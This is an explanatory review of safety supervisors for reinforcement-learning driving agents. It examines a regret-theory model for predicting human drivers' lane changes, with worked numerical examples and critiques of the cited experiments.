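# Safety supervisors for reinforcement-learning drivers that predict what human drivers will do

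## How a safety supervisor works with a learned driving agent

A safety supervisor is software that sits between a learned driving agent and the car. The agent proposes an action, such as accelerating or moving into the left lane. Before the car carries it out, the supervisor predicts how the surrounding cars will move in the near future, checks the proposed action against that prediction, and replaces the action if it looks unsafe. A supervisor is also called a safety filter, safety layer or shield, and the automated car it supervises is called the ego vehicle. Prediction matters most in mixed traffic, where automated and human-driven cars share the road, because human drivers do not transmit their intentions to other cars.

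The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error guided by a numerical score, so it would cause some crashes if it trained on a public road.

### Reinforcement learning on a two-lane road

In *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained an agent of this kind on a simulated 400-metre road with two lanes. At each step, the agent receives the state, here a list of twelve numbers. Eight give the relative distance and relative speed of the nearest cars ahead and behind in each lane, and the other four give the ego vehicle's lateral position, speed, steering angle and throttle. The agent then picks one of five actions: move left, move right, slow down, hold speed or speed up.

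The agent receives a reward after each action. Driving at the target speed of 12.5 metres per second (45 km/h) adds 10 points. A collision subtracts 2,000, following too closely subtracts 15, and straying from the centre of the lane subtracts 3. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted. Chen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

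Most of the learning goes into one function. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies a consistency condition, in which r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + 0.99 × (largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′) ]

If Q were known exactly, the agent could drive well by choosing the action with the highest value. Twelve continuous inputs allow far too many states for a table, so a neural network approximates Q. Training moves the network's output closer to the right-hand side of the equation.

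The agent also has to explore, which means trying actions whose value it has not yet estimated well. In this experiment, every action was random at the start, and the random share fell to 5% over the first 1,000 of 1,500 training runs. The program stores each experience (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer. Each network update draws 256 stored experiences from the buffer, so the agent can learn from the same event many times.

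### Why a trained agent still crashes

Without a supervisor, the agent crashed often while learning. Chen and colleagues put the collision rate at 14.5% of training runs in their text but 8.6% (129 collisions) in their table, and do not explain the difference. More importantly, 3.46% of trials still ended in a collision after the policy had settled.

During training, a learned driving agent can take dangerous actions because it explores. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019) gives the example of a motorway with concrete blocks along one side. An agent that explores at random may have to hit the blocks several times before its estimate of the value of changing lane to the right falls far enough. Even without exploration, some danger remains because the network only approximates Q, the value of each action in a given state, and an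 error in a single state can make a catastrophic action rank highest. The approximation is also least reliable in situations that training never covered, and real traffic will include some of those.

Chen and colleagues attributed most of their collisions to the agent's inability to estimate what human drivers were about to do. Either the ego vehicle changed lanes into a car already there, or a neighbouring car pulled into the ego vehicle's lane too suddenly for it to react. More training may not prevent the second kind of collision, because the twelve numbers in the state include nothing about the other driver's intention.

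### One decision, from observation to learning

In the test scenario, the ego vehicle drives in the left lane. Ten metres ahead in the right lane, a human driver is doing 5.56 metres per second (20 km/h) behind an equally slow car, but would prefer to do 12.5 metres per second. At its target speed, the ego vehicle would close the ten-metre gap in about 1.4 seconds.

The agent receives the state and proposes to speed up. In parallel, the supervisor predicts whether the driver on the right will pull out, using a model of lane-changing decisions based on regret theory, an account of how people weigh risky options. Suppose it predicts that the driver will. It then projects both cars forward over its prediction horizon, here 0.7 seconds, using their current speeds, the predicted lane change and the proposed action. If the distance between them falls below a set threshold at any moment, the supervisor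 treats the proposed action as unsafe and applies a fixed rule, which replaces an unsafe lane change with staying in lane and an unsafe acceleration with slowing down. A conventional feedback controller turns the final action into steering and throttle.

In the final step, learning, each override adds two entries to the replay buffer. One records the replacement action with the reward it earned. The other records the rejected action with the penalty for a collision, although none occurred. The agent can thus learn that accelerating was a bad idea without having to crash.

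Chen and colleagues recorded no collisions in training with this loop in place. The simulated human drivers followed the same decision model that the supervisor used to predict them, so the experiment shows only that the loop works when the prediction is right.

The same structure recurs across the field under different names. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) divide a safety filter into a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the agent when the monitor rejects the action. In the two-lane example, the monitor is the distance test and the fallback is staying in lane or slowing down. The distance test does not establish that this fallback keeps the car safe.

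### Penalties and cost limits

Most research on learned lane changing penalizes crashes in the reward and leaves the agent to learn how to avoid them, according to a review by Lenka and Bouroche (2023), *Safe Lane-Changing in CAVs Using External Safety Supervisors*. They found that designers typically add reward terms for headway and collisions, but that none of these designs guarantees that the agent never enters an unsafe state. The unsupervised agent of Chen and colleagues, for example, kept crashing even though the 2,000-point penalty applied throughout.

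A learned driving agent maximises expected return, so a crash penalty affects its choices only in proportion to the probability of a crash. If a certain style of driving leads to one crash in 100,000 trips, a 2,000-point penalty lowers the expected score by 0.02 points per trip (leaving discounting aside). The agent gains 500 times as much from a single step at the target speed. A larger penalty lowers the crash probability the agent will accept in exchange for reward, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) adds that very large penalties can also disturb learning.

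A more careful approach, the constrained Markov decision process, separates safety from the reward. The agent maximises its return subject to a budget on expected cumulative cost, and each failure adds to the cost. This lets the designer set how much risk is acceptable, but the budget limits only the average, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular trip is safe. For example, a policy that crashes on one trip in a thousand satisfies a limit of 0.001 expected collisions per trip.

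*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the stricter requirement as a probability of 1 that the agent never enters a failure state. It also proves that training under an ideal filter need not lower the agent's eventual return. The paper compares the approaches on two tasks with a small simulated robot car. Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm for the budgeted problem, committed the most violations of any method on one task and the second most on the other. A filter that simulated each proposed action followed by a safe stop allowed no violations in five runs of each task. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of which states are safe, allowed some. The robot had only walls and fixed pillars to avoid, so stopping was always safe, whereas stopping on a motorway may not be.

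### The safe set and the barrier condition

A supervisor has to do more than avoid states in which the cars are touching, because by the time a crash is one step away, it may be unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything has visibly gone wrong.

The safe set contains no collision states, and from every state in it, some sequence of actions keeps the car in the set indefinitely. Wang and colleagues define it this way and call a set with the second property control invariant. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, with maximum braking of 4 metres per second squared and no room to swerve, needs 50 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the obstacle, it is in the safe set. At 49 metres, it is outside the set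 because it can no longer avoid a crash, even though it has not hit anything yet.

A control barrier function turns membership of the safe set into a number. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. In the example, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, which gives 10 metres of margin at the 60-metre mark. In the form that suits a computer making decisions at regular intervals, the supervisor accepts an action only if

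h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

This condition lets the car use up at most a fraction γ of its remaining margin in one step. (This γ is not the discount factor, which the literature denotes by the same letter.) With γ = 0.2 and steps of a tenth of a second, the car at 60 metres may hold its speed for one step, because the margin then shrinks from 10 metres to exactly 8. A second step at the same speed would leave 6 metres, less than the required 6.4, so the car must begin to slow down. With γ = 1 it could hold its speed for five steps, until no margin remained, and would then have to brake at full force. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that smaller values keep the car further from the boundary. A car that starts inside the set and meets the condition at every step never leaves the set. *LA-RL* (2025)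 applies the same inequality to a reinforcement-learning agent for highway driving.

The function h is valid only if, from every state in the set, at least one available action satisfies the inequality above. Plain distance to the obstacle fails this test, since a car one metre away at 20 metres per second has no acceptable action left. Subtracting the stopping distance makes h valid, because full braking then keeps the margin constant. The supervisor can also work with an agent that chooses from a discrete list of actions, by evaluating the inequality for each action in turn. Lenka and Bouroche argue that barrier functions cannot serve such an agent because the method depends on derivatives, but their objection applies to the continuous-time version, and the inequality used here contains no derivative.

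The second, harder problem is that in traffic the next state includes the other cars, so nobody can compute h(next state) without assuming something about what their drivers will do.

### The first supervisors

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding for reinforcement learning in a 2017 paper. Their method treats driving as a game against the environment, which may make any move that a coarse model of the world permits. An algorithm computes in advance the states from which the agent can still avoid every forbidden outcome, and the shield allows only actions that lead to those states. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from (action masking) or correct the agent's choice afterward. In their driving test, where walls were the only hazards, a car learned to circle a block. The shielded agent never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing when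 the simulation ended.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kalabić and Chu, 2018) describes an adaptive cruise control supervised with a constraint-admissible set, a safe set computed from known equations of motion. The agent received a penalty whenever the supervisor corrected it, and the corrections gradually faded out as it learned the limits. A sequel, *Dynamics-Enabled Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Chu and Kalabić, 2019), explains why some kind of penalty is necessary. An agent whose unsafe actions never reach the car has no experience of their consequences, so the program must write a penalised "virtual" experience into the replay buffer. The sequel applied the method to a car's suspension, where the supervisor had to guard against a bump in the road.

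In work first presented in 2018, Isele and colleagues accounted for other traffic. Their ego vehicle had to turn at an intersection without signals, and could either wait or go at one of three accelerations. Checking every combination of moves by every car would take time that grows exponentially with the prediction horizon, so they assumed that each car keeps its present speed. They surrounded its projected position with a margin that widened over time to allow for some braking and acceleration, and masked out any acceleration that made the ego vehicle's path overlap one of these regions. They recorded no collisions over 20,000 simulated training runs. They acknowledged that the safety guarantee holds only if other drivers are not adversarial, and that the margins forbid some safe actions.

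Nageshrao and colleagues use an even simpler short-horizon check. It requires the gap to another car to exceed 15 metres plus the distance the cars would close in three seconds, so a car closing at 5 metres per second needs a gap of more than 30 metres. On a simulated three-lane motorway, training without the check always ended in collision, while training with it produced a usable policy after about 2,000 episodes. The check intervened less often when the agent kept learning after its initial training, but interventions never reached zero. The researchers attribute this to approximation error and the rigidity of their rules.

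Chen and colleagues later objected that earlier supervised agents, including those of Nageshrao and of Li, had trained among "oversimplified, non-interactive" vehicles. This criticism fits the supervisors much better than the simulated traffic, since none of the supervisors modeled how a driver decides. It is a little harsh on the traffic because other cars in Nageshrao's simulation changed lanes at random. In the two-lane scenario, a constant-speed projection keeps predicting that the slow car will stay in the right lane until it starts to move across, however strong its driver's reason for pulling out. Widening the margin would not solve this, because a margin that covered a sudden lane change would also cover the ego vehicle's own lane, and the supervisor would then keep the ego vehicle from overtaking anyone.

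## Predicting a human driver's lane change with regret theory

A driver stuck behind a slow car can stay in lane and lose time, or change lanes and risk a collision with a car approaching from behind. Chen and colleagues model the lane change as a choice between the two, and their supervisor predicts that the driver will take whichever option the model ranks higher.

The model covers only this situation. Chen and colleagues assume that drivers stay in their lane if they can already travel at their desired speed, or faster than the neighbouring lane. They also assume that the slow car ahead will not brake abruptly, so staying in lane is always safe.

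### Regret theory and probability weighting

In expected utility theory, the standard economic account of risky choice, people multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. In 1982, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory as an alternative, in which people also compare each outcome with what the other option would have brought and consider the regret they expect to feel.

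Suppose someone can pay $10 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1,000. In 99 cases out of 100, buying the insurance leaves the person $10 worse off than not buying it. In the remaining case, buying it leaves the person $990 better off. Each difference multiplied by its probability is $9.90, so a person who weighs differences in proportion to their size would be indifferent. Before weighting by probability, regret theory applies a function to each difference that enlarges large differences proportionally more than small ones. The $990 difference then outweighs the more likely $10 difference, and the person buys the insurance. If the function is a straight line, regret theory predicts the same choices as expected utility theory.

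Laboratory experiments only partly support regret theory. Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, confirmed that most people are averse to regret, but their participants did not show the risk attitudes the theory predicts.

Loomes and Sugden used probabilities as they stand. Chen and colleagues add a second psychological effect, probability weighting, in which people treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The economist Drazen Prelec gives an example. A person may prefer $100,000 for certain to a coin toss for $300,000, and yet prefer one chance in a million of $300,000 to two chances in a million of $100,000. In both pairs the larger prize is half as likely as the smaller one, so expected utility theory doesn't allow the switch. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a formula that does:

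w(p) = exp(−β₁ · (−ln p)^β₂)

Here p is the actual probability and w(p) is the weight it receives in the decision. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.65, which Prelec uses for one graph, a 1% chance counts as about 7% and a 90% chance as about 79%. Most experiments had found this pattern, in which people give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. The curve has this shape only if β₂ is below 1. If both parameters equal 1, the weight equals the probability.

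### Turning speeds and distances into costs and chances

A driver has to judge the odds and stakes of a lane change from the traffic, whereas a gambler in an experiment is told them. Chen and colleagues therefore needed formulas that turn speeds and distances into a chance of success and two costs.

The chance of success depends on the time to collision: how long the car in the other lane would take to reach the driver's car if both kept their present speeds. If the gap is d, the approaching car's speed is v_f and the driver's own speed is v_c, then

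time to collision = d / (v_f − v_c)

The driver compares the time to collision with τ, the time he or she needs to change lanes safely and comfortably. The estimated chance of success, p̂, is the time to collision divided by τ, up to a maximum of 1. If the approaching car is no faster than the driver's, p̂ is 1. Chen and colleagues describe this relation as speculation, and it is crude because it assumes that the chance rises linearly from zero at contact to 1 at τ.

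They take the cost of a collision to be proportional to the kinetic energy of the approaching car, so a car going twice as fast is four times as threatening. The cost of staying is lost time. A stretch of road that takes 10 seconds at 12.5 metres per second takes about 22.5 seconds at 5.56 metres per second, a delay of 12.5 seconds. How far ahead the driver thinks when judging the delay is a matter of temperament, and so is the exchange rate between lost time and danger. The model merges both into one personal constant, η. It then expresses the delay as a multiple of the cost of a collision:

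D = (η / v_f²) · (v_b / v_s − 1)

where v_b is the speed the driver would like to reach and v_s is the speed of the slow car ahead. On this scale a collision always costs 1. A faster approaching car makes D smaller, because the same delay then stands against a worse crash.

The supervisor can measure all of these speeds and distances except v_b, which exists only in the driver's head. Chen and colleagues suggest inferring it from the speed limit or from the traffic in the faster lane.

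### The net advantage of changing lanes

The model compares changing lanes with staying for each of two outcomes. If the lane change would succeed, staying wastes time, so changing lanes is better by D. If the lane change would end in a collision, changing lanes is worse by 1. Staying loses no time in that case, because the driver could not have gone faster anyway.

Each difference Δ then goes through the regret function

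q(Δ) = σ₁ · sinh(σ₂ · Δ) + σ₃ · Δ

The first term contains the hyperbolic sine, which is nearly linear near zero and grows roughly exponentially further out, so it can magnify large differences as regret theory requires. The second term is the difference multiplied by a constant. The function is symmetric between gains and losses, with q(−Δ) = −q(Δ).

The net advantage of changing lanes is the weighted sum of the two results:

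e = w(p̂) · q(D) + (1 − w(p̂)) · q(−1)

If e is positive, the model predicts that the driver will change lanes. Otherwise it predicts staying.

Chen and colleagues fitted the formulas' seven personal constants to the choices of one person. The constants for regret are σ₁ = 10.1795, σ₂ = 0.1130 and σ₃ = 0.5108, and those for probability weighting are β₁ = 9.9170 and β₂ = 2.3812. The constant for the delay penalty is η = 152.5796 m²/s², and the time needed to change lanes is τ = 3.5193 seconds.

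### A gap of ten metres

In the two-lane scenario, a human driver is stuck behind a slow car, with both moving at 5.56 metres per second, and wants to go 12.5. Suppose the ego vehicle is 10 metres behind the human driver in the other lane, approaching at 12.5 metres per second.

The ego vehicle is closing at 6.94 metres per second, so the time to collision is 10 / 6.94 = 1.44 seconds. Dividing this time by 3.52 gives an estimated chance of success of 0.41. The weighting function reduces this to 0.0005, as if success were almost impossible.

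The delay comes to D = (152.58 / 156.25) × (12.5 / 5.56 − 1) = 1.22. The regret function turns this into q(1.22) = 2.03, and the collision into q(−1) = −1.66. The net advantage is therefore

e = 0.0005 × 2.03 + 0.9995 × (−1.66) = −1.66

and the model predicts that the driver will stay.

The table repeats the calculation for larger gaps at the same speeds. Its last column uses the estimated chance directly, without weighting.

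| Gap | Time to collision | Estimated chance of success | Weight | e | e without weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.44 s | 0.41 | 0.0005 | −1.66 | −0.15 |
| 15 m | 2.16 s | 0.61 | 0.17 | −1.05 | +0.60 |
| 20 m | 2.88 s | 0.82 | 0.81 | +1.32 | +1.36 |
| 25 m | 3.60 s | 1 | 1 | +2.03 | +2.03 |

The prediction flips where the two parts of e cancel out, at a weight of 1.66 / (1.66 + 2.03) = 0.45. Without weighting, this corresponds to a chance of 0.45 and a gap of about 11.0 metres. With the fitted weighting, the chance must be 0.71 to have a weight of 0.45, so the prediction flips at a gap of about 17.3 metres. For gaps between these two distances, the supervisor predicts a different choice by the driver depending on whether the weighting is applied.

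The prediction also depends on the ego vehicle's speed. At a gap of 10 metres, the model predicts a lane change if the ego vehicle approaches at less than about 9.8 metres per second, because the other driver then has more time. Slowing down to guard against a lane change can therefore make one more likely.

### What the fitted constants do

Regret has almost no influence on these predictions. With σ₂ at 0.1130, the arguments of the hyperbolic sine are so small that the function is nearly linear, and with a linear function regret theory reduces to expected utility theory. Deleting the regret term would move the flip point by about a millimetre.

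The weighting function has the most influence on the prediction, and its fitted shape is the reverse of the usual finding. Prelec's curve for typical behaviour has β₂ below 1, whereas the fitted value is 2.38. This participant's curve underrates poor and middling chances and overrates very good ones, turning a 50% chance into less than 2% and a 90% chance into 95%. Prelec's mathematics permits values above 1, but the curve then loses the property that explains the lottery example. With Prelec's β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.65 in place of the fitted values, the flip point would be at about 12.1 metres instead of 17.3.

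This may not mean that the participant had an unusual attitude to probability. The chance that the driver has in mind is never measured. The model is built on the assumption that this chance rises in proportion to the time to collision, and any error in that assumption affects the fitted weighting function. A driver who considers any time below two seconds hopeless and any time above three seconds comfortable would produce much the same curve without misjudging any probability.

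The fitted cost of delay, 1.22, is even harder to take literally, because it would mean that the participant minded being stuck behind a slow car more than having a collision. The value may be this high because collisions in a driving simulator hurt nobody. It may also be poorly estimated, because the steep weighting curve leaves the cost with little influence, so the participant's choices could hardly determine it. Halving the cost would move the flip point only from 17.3 to 18.5 metres.

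The model then nearly reduces to a simple rule that the driver changes lanes if the time to collision exceeds about two and a half seconds. The threshold is 2.49 seconds at the speeds in the example, and rises only to 2.63 seconds if the approaching car travels at 16.67 metres per second instead of 12.5. Traffic researchers call rules of this kind gap acceptance models, which are much older than the regret model. The regret model adds a principled way for the threshold to vary with the speeds and the size of the delay, but with these constants the threshold varies little.

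### Evidence from one participant

Chen and colleagues tested the model in a pilot study with one person, who drove in a simulator on a two-lane road. They varied the speeds and distances of the surrounding cars and recorded each decision to change lanes or stay. They then fitted the seven constants by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options. The fitted model reproduced 83.33% of the decisions.

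The model scored 83.33% on the same decisions used to fit it. A model with seven adjustable constants can match part of a small data set by chance, and only testing it on new decisions would show how much of the match was accidental. The paper also omits the number of decisions and the share that were lane changes. If the participant stayed in lane five times out of six, a rule that always predicted staying would also have scored 83.33%.

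Even a perfect fit would describe only one driver. Another may take two seconds to change lanes, or five, and may care more or less about delay. If τ were two seconds instead of 3.52 and the other constants stayed the same, the flip point in the example would drop from 17.3 metres to 9.8, and the model would predict a lane change at ten metres. Chen and colleagues gave every simulated driver the same constants and left identifying different types of driver to future work.

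Measuring more people is possible but slow. The regret model grew out of a method for measuring one person at a time, which Jiang and Wang (2018) described in *A Human-Computer Interface Design for Quantitative Measure of Regret Theory*. Participants answered a series of short surveys in everyday language, and a program converted their answers into numbers. Jiang and Wang warn that psychological preferences, unlike physical quantities, change with the method of measurement. Constants from a survey may therefore differ from constants estimated from the same person's driving. A supervisor on the road also can't survey the drivers it encounters.

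Logistic regression normally converts a score such as e into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−e)). By this formula, the score of −1.66 at ten metres gives a 16% chance that the driver will change lanes. The supervisor uses only the sign of e, so it treats this driver the same as one who is certain to stay. A 16% chance seems large to ignore in a device meant to prevent collisions.

### Other models of the same choice

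Later research has mostly tested other models of lane changing, some of them based on other psychological theories. *Optimization of Lane-Changing Decision Model for Enhancing Human Factors* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and also weight probabilities. Since the fitted regret model relied mostly on probability weighting, prospect theory may well describe that participant equally well.

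*A car-following framework for traffic instability and lane changes* (2025) adds memory, which both theories lack. Each simulated driver has a frustration level that builds up while the neighbouring lane offers more room than the driver's own. This level sets the probability that the driver will attempt a lane change in the next second, and the attempt succeeds only if there is enough space. The regret model, by contrast, treats a driver who has just caught up with a slow car the same as one who has sat behind it for five minutes. The paper presents itself as the first to add psychological components to lane-changing models, but the regret model did so in 2019.

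Drift-diffusion models, which come from cognitive psychology, add timing in a different way. A simulated driver gathers noisy evidence for and against an action and acts when the total crosses a threshold, so the model predicts both the decision and when it will come. *Understanding driver cognition and decision-making behaviors in high-risk scenarios*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, applied this approach in a driving-simulator study. *Using Drift Diffusion Model to Analyze Cars' Lane Change Decisions* (2025) applied it to drivers stuck behind heavy vehicles. Timing matters to a supervisor that looks 0.7 seconds ahead, because even a driver who is certain to change lanes poses no danger within that horizon if the change is three seconds away.

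Data-driven models start from recordings and assume little about psychology. *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions* (2025) covers work with decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks. Chen and colleagues had rejected this approach because its predictions are hard to explain. *NOVA* (2026) weakens that objection by using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data and produces an equation a person can read.

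*NOVA* also applies a much stricter test than the regret model has faced. It uses NGSIM, a set of recordings of real motorway traffic, and measures balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each type of decision. A rule that always predicts staying in lane cannot score well on this measure, however rarely drivers change lanes. With three possible decisions, guessing gives about 33%. MOBIL, a rule that many traffic simulators use by default, reached 37.6%. The discovered formula reached 67.4% on vehicles not used to fit it.

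That is a large improvement, but the average error rate is still about one in three. The regret model's 83.33% is not comparable, because it measures fit to a familiar driver rather than prediction for unfamiliar ones. If the best readable formula for real traffic is wrong this often, a supervisor that treats one predicted decision as certain will sometimes prepare for the wrong manoeuvre.

### How drivers choose gaps in real traffic

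Road data give some idea of whether a 2.5-second threshold is realistic. In *Human-Like Lane Change Decision Model for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) ran highway trials with a fast car approaching from behind and derived two thresholds for a safe lane change from the drivers' perception of risk. Two thresholds leave room for uncertain cases between clearly safe and clearly unsafe, which the regret model's single flip point does not.

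*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reviews older measurements. In one analysis of more than 3,000 lane changes in ordinary traffic, drivers accepted a median gap of about 8 metres, although this depended strongly on relative speed. In another, rear-end near-crashes clustered at times to collision under two seconds. The participant's threshold of two and a half seconds is therefore plausible for a fairly careful driver. The 8-metre median is consistent with this threshold, since the fitted model always predicts a lane change into such a gap when the closing speed is below about 2.3 metres per second.

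The paper also compared 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of an automated car with 3,172 cases of a human driver cutting in front of another human, all from Waymo's public driving data. It found that drivers treat the two kinds of car differently. A model fitted to how people behave around other human drivers may therefore mispredict how they behave around an automated car, and nobody told the regret model's participant to imagine that the approaching car was automated.

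The regret model calculates the chance of success from the present speeds alone, so it ignores the possibility that the approaching driver will brake to let the other car in. Researchers at TU Delft and Waymo have built a model that predicts when a driver in danger will brake or swerve, according to IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026). It realistically matched human reaction times and choices in three situations: a car ahead braking suddenly, an oncoming car entering the lane, and a car failing to yield. The model does not predict who will decide to change lanes, but it could supply a better estimate of what happens when they do.

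In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), pairs of human drivers had to settle who would go first. Their speeds changed in distinct steps. The drivers held a plan for a while and then revised it at particular moments. This contradicts the common assumption in automated driving that people optimise their driving continuously. The result favours models of a single decision, such as the regret model, though it also means a driver may decide again a moment later.

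The pairs differed in who went first only within a limited range of starting positions and speeds. Outside that range, the starting positions and speeds determined who went first, regardless of who was driving. The same would hold for the regret model if τ were the only constant that varied from person to person. For values of τ between two and five seconds, the flip point in the worked example lies between about 10 and 25 metres. A supervisor could then predict a lane change into a 40-metre gap without any information about the driver, but for a 15-metre gap it would need an estimate of the driver's τ.

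## Checking an action against the prediction and replacing it

The regret model predicts only whether a human driver will change lanes. To judge the agent's proposed action, the supervisor then has to work out how close the two cars will come if the prediction is right.

### Projecting both cars 0.7 seconds ahead

Chen and colleagues divide the prediction horizon into 0.1-second steps. In each step, a car moves forward by its current speed times 0.1 seconds. The ego vehicle's speed changes with the proposed action, which can be to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, decelerate at the same rate, or do neither. A lane change adds sideways movement, at a constant 1.8 metres per second for the ego vehicle. At every step, the supervisor compares the distance between the cars with its threshold.

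At 1.8 metres per second, a car moves 1.26 metres sideways in 0.7 seconds. Chen and colleagues don't state their lane width, but Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, used lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 2 metres wide in the same driving simulator, CARLA. With those dimensions, a full lane change takes 1.9 seconds. Two cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes have 1.5 metres between their sides, so if one starts to pull out now, they are still 0.24 metres apart at the end of the 0.7-second horizon. A supervisor that checked only for contact would miss the start of the lane change.

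The proposed acceleration matters even less to the projection. Over seven steps, speeding up or slowing down puts the ego vehicle only 0.42 metres ahead of or behind where it would be at constant speed. In the same time, an ego vehicle at its target speed of 12.5 metres per second gains 4.9 metres on a car travelling at 5.56 metres per second. Whether the supervisor accepts an acceleration therefore depends almost entirely on where the cars already are and on the predicted lane change.

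A short horizon makes prediction easier. *Driving is a Game* (2025) found that at a horizon of 0.1 seconds, assuming constant velocity gave smaller errors than a neural network trained to predict traffic. But the shorter the horizon, the less a model of human decisions helps, because a decision takes time to affect a car's position. The regret model's fitted constant for the time the participant needed to change lanes comfortably was 3.5 seconds, five times the prediction horizon.

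Nageshrao and colleagues allow five seconds for a lane change. To make up for the uncertainty, their supervisor checks the gaps to the car ahead and to both cars in the target lane once a second, and steers the ego vehicle back if any gap becomes too small.

### The distance threshold

Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 18 metres, although their ego vehicle starts only 10 metres from the human driver who may pull out. Read literally, the rule would flag every action from the first step, including slowing down. The most plausible reading is that the distance counts only if both cars are in the same lane or are projected to be, but the paper does not say so. It also uses 18 metres in the reward, where the agent loses points for following more closely than that.

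On this reading, the threshold makes up for the short horizon when the ego vehicle comes up behind a slow car in its own lane. At the target speed, the supervisor starts flagging actions at a distance of 22.9 metres, because the projected distance then drops to 18 metres. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle needs 12.0 metres to match the slow car's speed, so it has plenty of room.

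If a car pulls out 10 metres ahead, the ego vehicle still needs 12.0 metres, so slowing down cannot prevent a collision unless the other driver speeds up promptly. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the maximum in the simulated car of Yan and colleagues, would reduce that distance to 4.0 metres, but Chen and colleagues gave the agent and its supervisor no action that brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared.

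### The replacement rules

The two fixed replacements, staying in lane and slowing down, apply to conflicts with other cars. If an action would take the ego vehicle off the road, the supervisor applies a default such as lane keeping.

Chen and colleagues do not say what happens if holding the present speed is unsafe, which is likely whenever a slower car pulls out. They also do not describe any check of the replacement action. Suppose a human driver is moving into the ego vehicle's lane, and the agent proposes to escape into the other lane. If the supervisor finds the other lane blocked, the replacement rule puts the ego vehicle back in the path of the human driver's car, without specifying any braking.

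Nageshrao and colleagues had earlier used a more graduated rule based on the time to collision. At two seconds or less, their supervisor brakes hard, at 4 metres per second squared. Between two and three seconds it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and above three seconds it holds the speed. In the ten-metre example the time to collision is 1.44 seconds, so this rule would brake hard and match the slower car's speed within 6.0 metres. The older, simpler supervisor would therefore avoid a collision that the newer one, which models human decisions, would not.

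A supervisor can also use the agent's own ranking of the actions to choose a replacement. Yan and colleagues describe a checker that tests the actions in order of their estimated value and executes the first one that passes. This keeps as much of the agent's plan as safety allows, and the car executes an unchecked replacement only if every action fails, which can happen in dense traffic. In Yan and colleagues' own system, a table lists the permitted actions for every combination of safe and unsafe gaps to the four neighbouring cars. If all four gaps are too small, the only permitted action is to hold the present speed, which the table labels safe even though the gap to the car ahead is already too short.

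### The CARLA experiment

Chen and colleagues tested their supervisor in CARLA, using only the three cars of the two-lane scenario. They trained two agents, one with the supervisor and one without. Both used a double deep Q-network, which refines the learning method described earlier by using two copies of the network. One copy chooses the best next action and the other estimates its value, because a single network tends to overestimate the value of the actions it picks. Each copy was small, with two layers of 64 units.

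A training run ended when the ego vehicle crashed or reached the end of the road. The unsupervised agent had 129 collisions and the supervised agent had none.

The text gives 1,500 training runs, but the table of settings gives 1,200. 1,500 is probably right, because the collision table's rate of 8.6% matches 129 collisions in 1,500 runs. The conflicting rate of 14.5% matches neither total.

The supervised agent also learned faster. It earned much higher rewards over the first 200 runs, partly because collisions did not cut its runs short. By about the 800th run, both agents earned similar rewards, although the unsupervised agent's still fluctuated. Chen and colleagues conclude that the supervisor blocked only actions that the agent should avoid anyway. That is reasonable for this road, but every run began with the cars in the same positions, so the agent never faced a situation where a blocked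 action might have been useful.

Zero collisions in 1,500 independent runs puts the true collision rate below about 0.2% per run, with 95% confidence. Since each run covers 400 metres, the result is compatible with one collision every 200 kilometres on this stretch of road.

The experiment also does not show whether the regret model helped, because Chen and colleagues did not test a supervisor that assumed constant speed or one that treated every neighbouring car as about to pull out. Either might have prevented the same 129 collisions.

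### Simulated drivers who obey the prediction

Chen and colleagues write that with their method "safety is guaranteed during training", and that the trained agent does not collide either. But the simulated human drivers followed the same regret model that the supervisor used to predict them, and that model reproduced only 83.33% of the real participant's decisions.

Sharing the model also helps explain why the supervisor's weak replacement action was sufficient in the experiment, because the model's drivers leave the ego vehicle enough room to slow down. If it approaches at its target speed, they pull out only when the gap exceeds about 17.3 metres, and it needs only 12.0 metres to slow down. They leave enough room at lower approach speeds too. No simulated driver pulled out at ten metres, but according to the regret model itself, a driver who needs two seconds for a lane change instead of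 three and a half would do so.

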